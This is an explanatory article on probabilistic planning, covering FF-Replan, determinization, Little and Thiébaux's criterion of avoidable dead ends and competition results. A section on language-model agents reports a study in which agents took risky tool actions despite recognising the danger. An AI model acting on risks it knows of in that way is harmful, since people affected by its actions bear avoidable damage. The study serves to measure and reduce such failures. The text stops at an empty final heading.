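# Probabilistically interesting domains and when it is enough to plan for one outcome

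## What does it mean to plan for one outcome, and why does it often work?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can choose a series of actions to get from a starting situation to a desired one. Actions often have more than one possible result. For example, a robot's gripper may drop a block, a traveller may miss a connecting flight, or a command may return an error. A planner can account for every possible result and its probability. It can also ignore chance by assuming that each action has a single result, planning on that assumption, and replanning when something else happens. The assumed result is called the action's nominal outcome, and choosing actions as if only nominal outcomes could occur is called nominal-outcome planning.

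In 2007 Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux asked which problems a planner does worse on because it ignores chance. They called those problems probabilistically interesting. A problem can involve a lot of chance and still not be interesting in this sense. The question now matters for software agents built on language models, which run commands, move money and send messages, often as though each step will go as intended.

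### A problem with chance in it

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a goal-oriented MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a cost for each action, a set of goal states and, usually, a known starting state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. An agent that reaches a goal state stays there and incurs no further cost.

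The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* retells a small example from Little and Thiébaux. You are on a roof and your ladder has fallen down. If you call out, someone will certainly put it back up. You could also climb down without it, but you climb badly, and there is a 40% chance that you fall and break your neck.

This MDP has four states: on the roof without a ladder (the start), on the roof with a ladder, on the ground (the goal), and dead. Suppose each action takes one unit of effort. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent may reach, and a trajectory is one possible sequence of states and actions from start to end. The policy "call for help, then use the ladder" has one trajectory, which takes two units of effort and ends on the ground. The policy "climb down unaided" takes one unit and has two possible trajectories, one ending on the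 ground with probability 0.6 and the other ending in death with probability 0.4. A policy's goal probability is its chance of ever reaching the goal, so the first policy has a goal probability of 1 and the second has 0.6.

Death in this example is a dead end, which Kolobov and colleagues define as a state from which even the best policy has zero probability of reaching the goal. Because the definition concerns only the goal, a dead end need not be a disaster. In their example, a traveller remembers a concert in another city only on the day it takes place. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time but is very expensive. A regular airline is far cheaper but has a layover, and missing the connection means missing the concert. That is a dead end, but it costs only the price of the ticket, so Kolobov and colleagues have the rational traveller take the airline.

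Their contrasting case is an ascent of Everest in which the climbers assign death an infinite cost. Every policy carries some chance of death, so every policy has an infinite expected cost, and the policies can't be ranked by expected cost. For such cases, Kolobov and colleagues propose maximizing the probability of reaching the goal first, then using cost to break ties.

### Two ways to discard the probabilities

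The main reason to ignore chance is to reduce computation. Value iteration, the textbook way to solve an MDP, starts with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each one from its neighbours until the values settle. A world described by thirty yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states. Classical planners, which handle problems without chance, use good rules of thumb to look only at states that seem to lie on the way to the goal. Some MDP algorithms also consider only the relevant states, but in the mid-2000s classical planners were much faster on large problems.

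Determinization turns a planning problem with chance into one without it, so that a fast classical planner can solve it. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes two ways to do this.

Single-outcome determinization keeps one result of each action and deletes the rest. The obvious choice is the most likely result, but you could also keep the one that makes the most new facts true. On the roof, climbing down unaided succeeds 60% of the time, so the determinized version treats it as always getting you to the ground. Climbing down takes one step and calling for help takes two, so a planner looking for the shortest plan chooses to climb down.

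Whether this method works depends on which result it keeps. One competition problem about air travel required a final action that very rarely took effect, so its most likely result was that nothing happened. With only that result left, no plan could reach the goal, although in the real problem an agent only had to repeat the action until it worked.

All-outcomes determinization turns each possible result of an action into a separate action. "Climb down unaided" becomes "climb down and arrive safely" and "climb down and fall". The planner is free to choose between them, so it chooses the safe arrival. The nominal outcome is now whichever result suits the plan, and a one-in-a-thousand success is as easy to choose as a certain one. The planner can also make use of failures. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem about stacking blocks, a failed pick-up drops the block onto the table. Moving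 a block there deliberately takes two actions, so the planner may plan on a failed pick-up instead, which takes one.

For this method, Yoon and colleagues can guarantee only that any action the planner selects begins some sequence with a non-zero chance of reaching the goal. This rules out actions that cannot lead to the goal, but the chance of success may still be arbitrarily small.

Jiménez, Coles and Smith refer to each action's "nominal effect" when describing the same planner. They point out that in some domains, plans built on nominal effects are so fragile that the planner has to replan too often.

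### The FF-Replan loop

FF-Replan combines determinization with an existing classical planner, FF, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001. It works like this:

1. The program determinizes the problem and records which real action each simplified action came from.
2. FF searches the simplified problem for a sequence of actions from the current state to the goal.
3. The program steps through that plan on paper, as it were, and stores every state it expects to pass through, together with the action planned there.
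4. It carries out the first action in the real environment and observes the state that results.
5. It looks this state up in its store. If the state is there, it carries out the stored action. If not, something unexpected has happened, and it goes back to step 2 with the new state as the starting point.
6. It stops when it reaches a goal state.

Suppose a robot has to put a red block on a blue one, and its gripper slips one time in four. If the red block starts on the table, the plan is to pick it up and put it on the blue block. A slip leaves the red block on the table, which is the starting state. The store already has an action for that state, so the robot tries again. If the red block had started on top of a green one, a slip would leave it on the table, a state that wasn't in the plan. FF would make a new plan from there, no longer than the old one.

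The store gradually becomes a partial policy that covers only the states FF's plans have passed through. It does not prepare for surprises in advance, and its quality cannot be guaranteed. Röger and Keller (2018) teach a simpler version in their university lecture *Planning and Optimization F6. Determinization-based Algorithms*, which keeps no store and replans after every action. They warn that, in the worst case, the loop never gets out of a cycle. Yoon and colleagues mention breaking out of loops as a future improvement.

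### Why trying again is usually enough

Suppose an action costs c, works with probability p, and changes nothing when it fails. Let V be the expected cost of whatever remains to be done after it has worked, and Q the expected cost of the whole business, starting from before the first attempt. The agent pays c. With probability p it then has V left to pay, and with probability 1 − p it is back where it began and has Q ahead of it again:

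Q = c + p·V + (1 − p)·Q

Collecting the Q terms and dividing by p gives

Q = c/p + V

If an agent repeats an action until it works, and each attempt takes time c and independently succeeds with probability p, the expected time to success is c/p. An action that takes a minute and works four times in five therefore takes a minute and a quarter on average. If it works one time in ten, it takes ten minutes. The agent eventually succeeds in both cases, because the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. At p = 0.8, the chance of five straight failures is about 1 in 3,000.

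The derivation comes from Keyder and Geffner's *The HMDP Planner for Planning with Probabilities* (2008). They call a problem with only such actions a self-loop MDP, and they show that it has the same optimal costs as a problem without chance in which each action costs c/p, since chance affects only how many times the agent must repeat an action.

FF-Replan doesn't make even that correction, and counts every step equally, whatever its probability of success. If every action has the same probability, this does no harm, because the expected number of attempts grows by the same factor for every plan. If the probabilities differ, FF-Replan can choose a worse plan. A route with one step that works a tenth of the time takes ten attempts on average, while a route with three steps that each work nine times in ten takes about 3.3. The all-outcomes version chooses the single step, which still reaches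 the goal but wastes effort.

A failure usually changes the world, and the agent may have to spend an extra r to get back to where it can try again. The expected cost is then (c + (1 − p)·r)/p. With c = 1, p = 0.8 and r = 3, that is 2 instead of 1.25. *POrTAL* (2025), which presents a planning method influenced by FF-Replan, gives a household example. A robot is looking for a cup that is probably on the desk but may be on the kitchen table. The best plan is to check the kitchen table on the way to the desk. With FF-Replan, the robot will generally go to the desk first. If the cup isn't there, it walks back to the table, so it still finds the cup but walks farther.

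Planning for one outcome can also make sense when the probabilities are unreliable, since an exact calculation with bad numbers may be no better than a rough one without them. Röger and Keller recommend the method when information about probabilities is noisy, as when a robot navigates uncertain terrain, and also when actions simply succeed or fail.

The retry formula requires attempts to be independent, with the same p each time. A gripper that sometimes slips roughly meets this condition, but a command with a misspelled file name fails every time. Replanning helps in the second case only if the agent learns something from the failure, as it often can from an error message.

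Dead ends are the more serious exception. In the formula with the detour, r is the effort of getting back, but getting back from a dead end is impossible. Neither determinization helps the planner avoid dead ends. The single-outcome version usually omits the fatal outcome because it isn't the most likely one. The all-outcomes version keeps it as a separate action, which the planner has no reason to choose. In the roof example, planners using either version therefore climb. The all-outcomes planner recognizes the dead end only after the climber has fallen, when it finds no plan and stops acting.

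### A surprise winner

Yoon and colleagues' planner won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004, against a field made up mostly of MDP solvers. The result surprised them. They spoke of the method's "strawman nature" and hoped that somebody would soon beat it. They attributed the win partly to the speed of classical planners and partly to the test problems, most of which, in their view, didn't make full use of the difficulty that chance can add. According to Little and Thiébaux, whether a problem needs probabilities depends on whether it has dead ends that the agent could make less likely by choosing differently.

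Planners continued to use determinization after that. Röger and Keller list the winners of the competition's probabilistic tracks up to 2018, and all of them used it somewhere. The later winners mostly used it to get quick estimates inside a planner that accounted for probabilities.

### The same loop in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model works in a similar way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The model requests a command, the surrounding program runs it and adds the output to the model's prompt, and the model uses that output to try again, until it has no more commands to request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides that company's coding agent into similar phases of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. When such an agent issues a command expecting it to work, reads an error,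 and writes a corrected command, it does roughly what FF-Replan does in steps 2 to 5. Most errors in a terminal waste a few seconds, so the retry formula explains much of why this works well.

The loop alone proves little, though, because an agent following the best possible policy for an MDP would also act, look and act again. A nominal-outcome planner differs in how it picks the next action, and there is some experimental evidence on that.

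Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared cautious and "aggressive" language-model planners. In one test environment, the agent had to fetch a coin in nine-room floor plans without knowing how the rooms connected. The aggressive planners assumed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin, and replanned only when the simulator rejected a move. They could use statistical hints, for example that one room lies directly east of another 86% of the time. In one setup, the model wrote a description of the building in a formal language, and Metric-FF, an extension of FF, searched for the route. The models tended to write the hints down as plain facts, especially when the stated percentage was high. This is very close to single-outcome determinization, although nobody had asked the models to do it.

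With the hints, the aggressive planners solved about as many problems as the cautious ones with about 40% fewer calls to the model, but they made many more failed moves. A rejected move in this simulator leaves everything as it was, so a wrong guess only uses up an attempt and can't lead to a dead end. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend aggressive planning where failures are easy to recover from, such as a wrong click on a familiar website, and cautious planning for something like a laboratory protocol. They haven't tested either recommendation outside the simulator.

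Language model agents differ most from FF-Replan in what happens to their knowledge of risk. FF-Replan removes the probabilities before it plans, whereas a language model keeps what it learned about what can go wrong and may well mention it. That knowledge need not affect what the agent does, however. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li et al., 2025) tested this with 328 risky situations in simulated tools. Models recognized the danger more than 98% of the time when given a general description of the situation and the action, and 78% of the time on average when given the full record of an agent taking the action. When the models were themselves the agent, just before the risky step, they acted safely in at most 26% of cases.

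Those last figures are weak evidence of how often agents act riskily in ordinary use, because Tang and colleagues built the test from runs in which agents had already done something risky, and they counted only the top safety score as a pass. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025 and are well behind current ones. The gap between what the models knew and what they did is more informative than the exact rates, and so is the method that narrowed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate rose from 18% to 80% when a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action using a general description of the situation. The model already had the relevant knowledge but mostly failed to use it when choosing what to do.

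## What makes a problem probabilistically interesting?

FF-Replan's success led to suggestions that planners might not need probabilities. Little and Thiébaux (2007) responded in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* by describing the problems on which planners do need them. They presented the paper at a workshop of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS). In the workshop's preface, *W6. International Planning Competition* (ICAPS, 2007), the organizers invited work on which problem structures suit which types of planner, and why.

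*Probabilistically interesting planning problems* restates the paper's conditions in plain language. A problem is probabilistically interesting if several trajectories lead to the goal, the agent's choices affect which one it follows, and there is a dead end that the agent can avoid, but not trivially.

### The conditions one by one

Several trajectories must lead from the start to the goal. Suppose you are on the roof again, but nobody is within earshot. Climbing down unaided is the only way to the ground, so every planner that finds a way down finds that one. You still have a 40% chance of falling, but a planner that considers this risk can do no better than one that ignores it.

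The agent's choices must also affect the trajectory. Suppose people can hear you, and calling out is the only thing you can do. Half the time somebody puts up a ladder, and the other half somebody throws you a rope. Either will get you down. There are two trajectories to the goal, but chance alone determines which one you follow, so a planner cannot make a wrong choice.

Finally, the problem must have a dead end that the agent can avoid non-trivially. This means that somewhere on a path to the goal, the agent must have a choice between two actions, one more likely than the other to lead to the dead end. The goal must still be reachable after either action. The original roof example qualifies, because you might reach the ground whether you climb or call for help, but only climbing can kill you.

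Many problems that involve a lot of chance don't meet this condition. Blocksworld, for example, has no dead ends, because the robot can always pick up a dropped block.

Other problems have dead ends that no choice makes less likely. Suppose you can climb down the east wall or the west wall, and the chance of a fatal fall is 40% on each.

A dead end can also be trivially avoidable. If jumping off the roof is always fatal, a planner doesn't need probabilities to reject it, because no plan that includes a jump ends with you safely on the ground.

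When a dead end is not trivial to avoid, avoiding it often means taking a precaution that the agent could skip. *An Experimental Comparison of Classical, FOND and Probabilistic Planning* (Hertle, Dornhege and colleagues, 2014) describes a household robot that has to tidy some rooms. When the robot handles an object on a table, it succeeds 30% of the time, or 90% if it first uses its sensors to locate the objects there. It can't recover an object that falls on the floor, so that object will never reach its proper place. Looking first takes an extra step, and the robot might succeed without it, so a planner searching for the shortest plan can leave it out.

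### Are the conditions necessary and sufficient?

According to the blog post, the conditions are necessary and sufficient, and a planner that determinizes a problem meeting them will do worse than a probabilistic planner. This is broadly right, but the post's informal wording should be a little more precise.

The condition about dead ends implies the other two. If the agent can still reach the goal after either of two actions, there must be at least two trajectories to the goal, and the agent's choice affects which one it follows. So you only have to look for an avoidable dead end, though the other conditions are useful for ruling a problem out quickly.

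You also have to consider all the dead ends together. Suppose you want to reach the street. Climbing the east wall has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. The west wall is easy to climb, but you have a 40% chance of ending up in a walled yard with no way out. You can avoid either dead end by choosing the other wall, but your chance of reaching the street is 60% either way, so no planner can do better than another.

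Later dangers matter too. Two actions may be equally safe in themselves, while one of them leads to a stretch where dead ends are harder to avoid. Some notation makes this easier to state. Let G(s) be the highest goal probability that any policy can achieve from state s. For an action a, let

G(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · G(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the agent's chance of reaching the goal if it takes action a and then does the best it can. The problem has an avoidable dead end if, in some state that the agent can reach, two actions a and b satisfy

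G(s, a) > G(s, b) > 0

On the original roof, calling for help has a value of 1 and climbing has a value of 0.6, so the problem is interesting. Jumping has a value of 0, so it can't be b.

When a problem meets this condition, a planner that ignores probabilities can go wrong, but won't necessarily. Suppose the chance of a fatal fall is 10% on the east wall and 40% on the west wall, and each descent takes one step. Single-outcome determinization keeps the safe descent for both walls, and all-outcomes determinization lists a safe descent and a fall for both. Swapping the two percentages would change neither simplified problem, so the planner would choose the same wall either way, and would pick the safer one only by luck.

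If a problem has no avoidable dead ends, planning with all-outcomes determinization doesn't reduce the probability of reaching the goal. The planner chooses only actions that keep the goal possible, and in such a problem all those actions are equally good. Suppose the agent follows each plan until something unexpected happens, then replans. If no plan is longer than L steps and no possible outcome has a probability below ε, each new plan has a chance of at least ε^L of working exactly as written. Because this bound is the same for every attempt, eventually either a plan works or the agent reaches a dead end that it could not have made less likely.

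This argument doesn't cover single-outcome determinization. Hertle and colleagues point out that keeping only the most likely outcomes can remove every path to the goal. The planner failed on the air travel problem for this reason, not because of an avoidable dead end.

Whether a problem is probabilistically interesting also depends on what counts as a dead end. The blog post's definition matches the one from Kolobov and colleagues. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) deals with planning where actions have several possible outcomes but no probabilities. A state is a dead end there if the problem has no solution from that state, and planners usually look for a solution that guarantees reaching the goal. By that stricter standard, you are in a dead end if you are alone on the roof with a 60% chance of climbing down safely. An all-outcomes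 planner wouldn't detect this dead end, because its simplified problem still contains a one-step plan to the ground.

Later papers also use Little and Thiébaux's idea more loosely. *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* applies the term "probabilistically interesting" to domains that "have the potential for deadends". Strictly, a possible dead end isn't enough, because it might be unavoidable or trivially avoidable. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld cite the 2007 paper for the broader point that replanning on a determinized problem "has trouble handling probabilistic subtlety".

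### Three compilations of the roof problem

Little and Thiébaux used the roof example to compare three ways of determinizing a problem, and they called each simplified version a compilation. Two are familiar from FF-Replan: keeping only the most likely outcomes, and keeping all outcomes and looking for the shortest plan. The third also keeps all outcomes but gives an outcome with probability p a cost of −log p.

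The costs use logarithms because classical planners are better at adding costs than at multiplying them. The chance that a whole plan goes as written is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes. Since log(a·b) = log a + log b, a planner that minimizes the sum of −log p finds the plan most likely to go as written. Jiménez, Coles and Smith use the same costs in *Planning in probabilistic domains using a deterministic numeric planner*. In their Blocksworld example, a pick-up succeeds with probability 0.75, so that outcome costs −ln 0.75, or about 0.288.

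They first considered a different measure, in which each outcome has a cost of 1 − p and the planner minimizes the product of these costs. They called it theoretically correct but dropped it because planners handle products badly. In fact, it would also give wrong answers, because any step whose outcome is certain has a cost of zero, which makes the whole product zero however risky the other steps are.

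Hertle and colleagues use another cost, 1/p, the retry formula for an action that takes one unit of effort. The table shows what each method does in the roof example, where climbing takes one step, and calling for help and using the ladder together take two.

| Determinization | Cost of climbing unaided | Cost of calling for help | Choice | Goal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome only | 1 | 2 | Climb | 0.6 |
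| All outcomes, shortest plan | 1 | 2 | Climb | 0.6 |
| All outcomes, cost 1/p | 1.67 | 2 | Climb | 0.6 |
| All outcomes, cost −log p | 0.51 | 0 | Call for help | 1 |

The most-likely-outcome planner and the shortest-plan planner both climb, as before, because the chance of a fall adds nothing to the cost of climbing.

The 1/p cost accounts for the probability, but it is based on the assumption that a failed attempt changes nothing. It adds two-thirds of a step to the cost of climbing for repeated attempts, even though a climber who breaks their neck can't try again. This addition is too small to make the cost of climbing higher than the cost of calling for help.

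With the logarithmic cost, climbing down safely has a cost of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Calling for help and using the ladder are both certain to work, so each has a cost of −ln 1 = 0, and the plan that uses the ladder has a total cost of 0. This planner therefore chooses the best policy, even though it works on a determinized problem that meets all of Little and Thiébaux's conditions. So the claim that determinization makes a planner do worse on such problems applies to planners that discard the probabilities, not to every planner that determinizes.

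The planners respond differently to changes in the chance of a fall. If it rises above 50%, the most-likely-outcome planner treats climbing as certain death and calls for help. The 1/p planner also switches to calling for help at that point, because climbing now costs more than two steps. The shortest-plan planner would still climb at 99%. The planner with logarithmic costs calls for help even if the chance of a fall is one in a million, which is correct if the only aim is to maximize the probability of reaching the ground.

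### The likeliest trajectory and the best policy

The logarithmic cost fails on other problems. Suppose you are on the roof of a taller building and have two ways down:

- **Route A:** You climb down an old drainpipe. It holds with probability 0.7. Otherwise you fall and die.
- **Route B:** You press a button, and one of two lifts arrives, each with probability 0.5. Either lift takes you safely to the ground.

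Taking a lift is the best choice because it always works. But all-outcomes determinization splits pressing the button into two actions, one that brings the left lift and one that brings the right. A plan can include only one of them, so each plan that uses a lift gets a penalty of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, while the drainpipe gets −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. The planner therefore chooses the drainpipe, which gets you down only 70% of the time.

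The planner correctly calculates that a plan relying on the left lift has only a 50% chance of going as written. It should have calculated the chance of reaching the ground, which is higher because you can take the right lift if that one arrives instead.

A policy can include an action for each lift, so its goal probability adds up the chances of all the trajectories that end at the goal:

goal probability of a policy = Σ (probability of each trajectory that reaches the goal)

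The lift policy has two such trajectories, each with probability 0.5, for a total of 1. The drainpipe policy has one, with probability 0.7. A planner that uses −log p looks for the largest single term in any of these sums, 0.7, when it should look for the largest sum.

This mistake doesn't show in the original roof example because the best policy there has only one trajectory. Calling for help always leads to the ladder, and the ladder always leads to the ground. That trajectory has a probability of 1, so no other trajectory can be more likely and no other policy can have a higher probability of reaching the goal.

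The probability of a policy's most likely trajectory to the goal is a lower limit on its goal probability, because a sum of probabilities can't be smaller than its largest term. But this limit may be far below the goal probability. If there were ten lifts, each equally likely to arrive, each trajectory would have a probability of 0.1. A planner comparing only these probabilities would choose a drainpipe that held with probability 0.11 over the lifts, even if taking whichever lift arrived were completely safe.

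Replanning can't correct this, because the drainpipe's weakness shows only when you fall. If the drainpipe broke harmlessly while you were still on the roof, the planner would replan and you would take a lift. Scoring single trajectories therefore lowers the probability of reaching the goal only when the mistaken choice can lead to a dead end.

The cruder compilations can even do better on this problem. Suppose Route A takes three steps, because you have to climb over a railing and cross a ledge to reach the drainpipe, while Route B takes only two, pressing the button and riding down. A planner that minimizes the number of steps now chooses the lift and always succeeds, although it ignores the risk. The planner with logarithmic costs still chooses the drainpipe, provided the extra steps are certain to work. So none of the three compilations is best on every problem.

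### What goal probability leaves out

The conditions concern only the probability of ever reaching the goal. Some planners try to maximize this probability. For example, *From FOND to Robust Probabilistic Planning* (Camacho, Muise and McIlraith, 2016) presents one that does so by computing policies that bypass avoidable dead ends. This objective makes sense when reaching the goal matters much more than how the agent gets there.

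The measure doesn't include plan cost. In *POrTAL*, a robot looking for a cup walks to the desk and then back to the kitchen table. It always finds the cup in the end, so its problem isn't probabilistically interesting, however far it has to walk.

A planner that maximizes goal probability also treats all dead ends alike. Suppose your goal is to be at dinner by eight, and there are two ways down from the roof. The first has a 70% chance of getting you there on time and otherwise makes you late. The second has an 80% chance and otherwise kills you. Both failures are dead ends because you can no longer reach the goal, so the planner chooses the second way despite its 20% chance of killing you.

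Harm isn't a dead end if the goal doesn't include avoiding it. If your goal is only to be on the ground, and you drop your phone off the roof on the way down, you still reach the goal. Breaking the phone counts as a failure only if the goal includes keeping it intact.

The conditions also don't distinguish between large and small differences in risk. If one action is fatal one time in a million and another is safe, the problem is probabilistically interesting, just as it would be if the risk were 40%. So you can't tell from the label alone whether better planning is worth the effort. That depends on how much less likely the simpler planner would be to reach the goal.

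The conditions also take the probabilities as given. In the roof example, somebody will certainly put the ladder back if you call. Real neighbours might help the first time and ignore you the fourth. You could still describe that with an MDP by including the number of earlier calls in the state. A burglar who has taken the ladder and wants to keep you on the roof is harder to describe, because whether help arrives may depend on what the burglar expects you to do, and an MDP with fixed probabilities can't represent that.

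## Does the criterion predict where replanning fails?

If Little and Thiébaux are right, planners that ignore chance should do badly on problems with avoidable dead ends and about as well as other planners on the rest. Results from the 2004 and 2006 competitions make it possible to check this. A server simulated each problem and gave every planner up to 30 attempts at it, and the organizers counted how many attempts reached the goal and how many actions those took. Yoon and colleagues report results for both versions of FF-Replan on both sets of problems, although the only official entry was the most-likely-outcome version, in 2004.

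### The 2004 and 2006 competitions

The 2004 results fit the criterion well. Fourteen of the 20 problems came from Blocksworld or from Boxworld, which is about delivering boxes between cities. The worst that can happen in these domains is that a block falls or a truck ends up in the wrong city. The all-outcomes version reached the goal in all 30 attempts at each of these problems. The most-likely-outcome version did the same on 12 and never succeeded on the other two, apparently because FF took too long to find plans.

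Three problems had dead ends that a careful planner could make less likely:

- **Exploding blocks:** Putting down a block can set it off and destroy whatever is underneath. The safe method is to set each block off over something you don't need, and only then build the tower. The all-outcomes version succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts and the most-likely-outcome version in 3.
- **Tires:** A car can take a route with spare tires along the way or a route without any. Both versions succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts.
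- **Towers of Hanoi:** In this puzzle about moving a stack of disks, the planner may move two disks at once, which is quicker but more likely to end in a dead end. The all-outcomes version succeeded 11 times and the most-likely-outcome version never did.

The clearest test is a second tire problem, which was similar to the first except that a driver with a flat tire could pay for roadside assistance, so there was no dead end. Both versions of FF-Replan succeeded in all 30 attempts.

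On the original tire problem, one competitor succeeded 30 times out of 30, so FF-Replan made a real mistake by taking the route without spares. The exploding blocks results are harder to interpret. FF-Replan did badly there but still did better than every other planner. None of the others succeeded even once, including those that took probabilities into account.

That happened more often in 2006, when there were nine domains (families of similar problems) with 15 problems each. The percentages below are the share of attempts that reached the goal.

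| 2006 domain | Dead ends | FF-Replan, all outcomes | FF-Replan, most likely outcome | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | No | 86% | 77% | 100% |
| Elevators | No | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Random | No | 100% | 73% | 65% |
| Zeno World | No | 100% | 7% | 27% |
| Exploding Blocksworld | Yes | 52% | 52% | 43% |
| Drive | Yes | 71% | 0% | 56% |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 54% | 0% | 23% |
| Schedule | Yes | 51% | 0% | 54% |
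| Tireworld | Yes | 82% | 69% | 91% |

The criterion poorly predicts where FF-Replan lost to its rivals in 2006. The all-outcomes version beat every competitor in three of the five domains with dead ends and came a close second in the other two. Its largest deficit was in Blocksworld, which has no dead ends.

One of the two explanations Yoon and colleagues give is that the rivals couldn't handle large problems. The number of actions supports this. In Exploding Blocksworld, FF-Replan's successful attempts took 19 actions on average, while those of FPG, the official winner, took fewer than four, so FPG probably succeeded mostly on small instances. FF-Replan's losses in Blocksworld and Elevators also came from slow planning on large instances.

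The other explanation is that many instances were easy. In the 2006 version of Exploding Blocksworld, a destroyed table no longer ended the attempt immediately, and the main precaution was to put blocks down as few times as possible. A planner looking for a short plan tends to do that anyway. In Tireworld, many instances didn't require a careful choice of route. In those that did, Yoon and colleagues thought FF-Replan had been lucky not to get flat tires. Luck is a weak explanation for a result averaged over 30 attempts per problem, unless the planner also happened to pick good routes.

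Risk still mattered in Exploding Blocksworld, where Yoon and colleagues report that a variant of FF-Replan did significantly better than the plain version. The variant simulated each available action several times, using FF-Replan for the steps after it, and then chose the action with the best average result. This comparison is a fairer test of the criterion than the competition ranking, because both planners used the same fast search and only the variant took the risk of the next action into account.

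The success rates alone can't show whether the criterion predicts where replanning fails, either. The all-outcomes version averaged 62% in the domains with dead ends and 95% in the others, but some of that difference may be impossible to avoid. Unavoidable dead ends are common when actions may fail or resources are limited (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016, *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*). Whether a success rate of 52% is poor or excellent depends on whether the best policy achieves 95% or 53%.

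### Which outcome the planner keeps

The air travel problem whose final action rarely takes effect came from the 2004 competition, where it was called ztravel. It had no dead ends. The all-outcomes version included the rare successful outcome in its plan and reached the goal in all 30 attempts. The most-likely-outcome version left that outcome out, so it had no plan and never reached the goal.

The related Zeno World domain produced nearly the same split in 2006. The all-outcomes version always reached the goal but needed 246 actions on average. The same cause may explain why the most-likely-outcome version scored zero in Schedule. Its goal requires processing certain types of data packet, some of which arrive very rarely. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome may therefore never plan for their arrival.

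Picking the most likely outcome can also go wrong when nearly identical outcomes are listed separately. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) tested FF-Replan with rules that a program had learned about handling objects. The rules sometimes split the expected result into several outcomes that differed only in irrelevant details, such as whether an object ended up upright. Each had a low probability, so FF-Replan could pick a different result even if these outcomes together were more likely. Keeping all outcomes didn't solve the problem, because FF-Replan then relied on unlikely side effects, for example to get a ball onto the table.

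The choice of outcome can also make a planner succeed where it would otherwise fail. Little and Thiébaux introduced triangle-tireworld, in which a car has to cross a triangular road map. In the version that Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) describe in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, each move has a 50% chance of causing a flat tire, and a car with a flat can't continue unless there is a spare where it stopped. Only one route has a spare at every stop, and there are shorter routes. If a shorter route passes through four places without spares, the car has a one in sixteen chance of getting through.

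This is a very clear case of an avoidable dead end. Yet when Pineda and Zilberstein ran ten instances of it with 50 attempts each, the single-outcome version of FF-Replan always reached the goal. The two outcomes of a move were equally likely, and the program happened to break the tie by keeping the one with a flat tire. If every move causes a flat, a plan works only if there is a spare at every stop, so the planner took the safe route without comparing risks. The all-outcomes version planned for no flats, and its success rate fell quickly as the maps got larger. Pineda and Zilberstein point out that the single-outcome version would have done much worse if the program had broken the tie the other way.

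In the exploding-blocks tests, neither version matched the best planner, but the gap was moderate. The best planner, which allowed for up to three departures from its assumed outcomes, succeeded in 252 of 500 attempts, compared with 200 for the all-outcomes version and 187 for the single-outcome version.

### The 2024 comparison

*JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* (Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner, 2024) reports a broader test on 12 domains from the 2011 and 2014 competitions, with ten instances of each. The test couldn't include FF-Replan because many things can happen at once in these domains, and one action may have too many possible results to list. In Wildfire, for example, each cell of a grid may or may not catch fire at each step, so even a five-by-five grid can have millions of possible next states.

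Instead, they tested GurobiPlan, which turns the problem into a set of equations and constraints and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. GurobiPlan removes chance by replacing each random quantity with its mean, so a 30% chance that something happens becomes the number 0.3. Their comparison includes PROST, which won both competitions. PROST tries out many possible futures and uses their probabilities. Both planners choose a new action at every step, so the main difference of interest is how they treat chance.

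A score of 1 means the best average result that any tested planner achieved on an instance, and 0 means the result of doing nothing or acting at random, whichever is better. The table shows the scores with five seconds of planning per step, and its second column marks the domains for which Gimelfarb and colleagues mention dead ends.

| Domain | Dead ends | GurobiPlan | PROST | PROST's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
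| TriangleTireworld | Yes | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Navigation | Yes | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| CrossingTraffic | Yes | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| SysAdmin | No | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Tamarisk | No | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Traffic | No | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| GameOfLife | No | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Elevators | No | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| SkillTeaching | No | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| CooperativeRecon | Yes | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
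| Wildfire | No | 0.69 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| AcademicAdvising | Yes | 0.79 | 0.38 | −0.41 |

The three largest leads are all in domains with dead ends. In Navigation, a robot must cross a grid in which each cell may make it disappear for good. Longer routes go through safer cells, so a planner that prefers short routes sends the robot through the most dangerous cells. In CrossingTraffic, a robot must reach a goal without colliding with obstacles that arrive at random.

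CooperativeRecon and AcademicAdvising also have dead ends but don't fit this pattern. In CooperativeRecon, a rover looks for signs of life with tools that can be damaged. In AcademicAdvising, a student has to pass a set of courses before time runs out, and many courses have prerequisites. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest that GurobiPlan does well in both because working backwards from the goal helps, such as from the required courses to their prerequisites. PROST searches forwards and may not find the right sequence in time. The AcademicAdvising result is quite uncertain because the two planners' 95% confidence intervals overlap.

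### Other reasons for a low score

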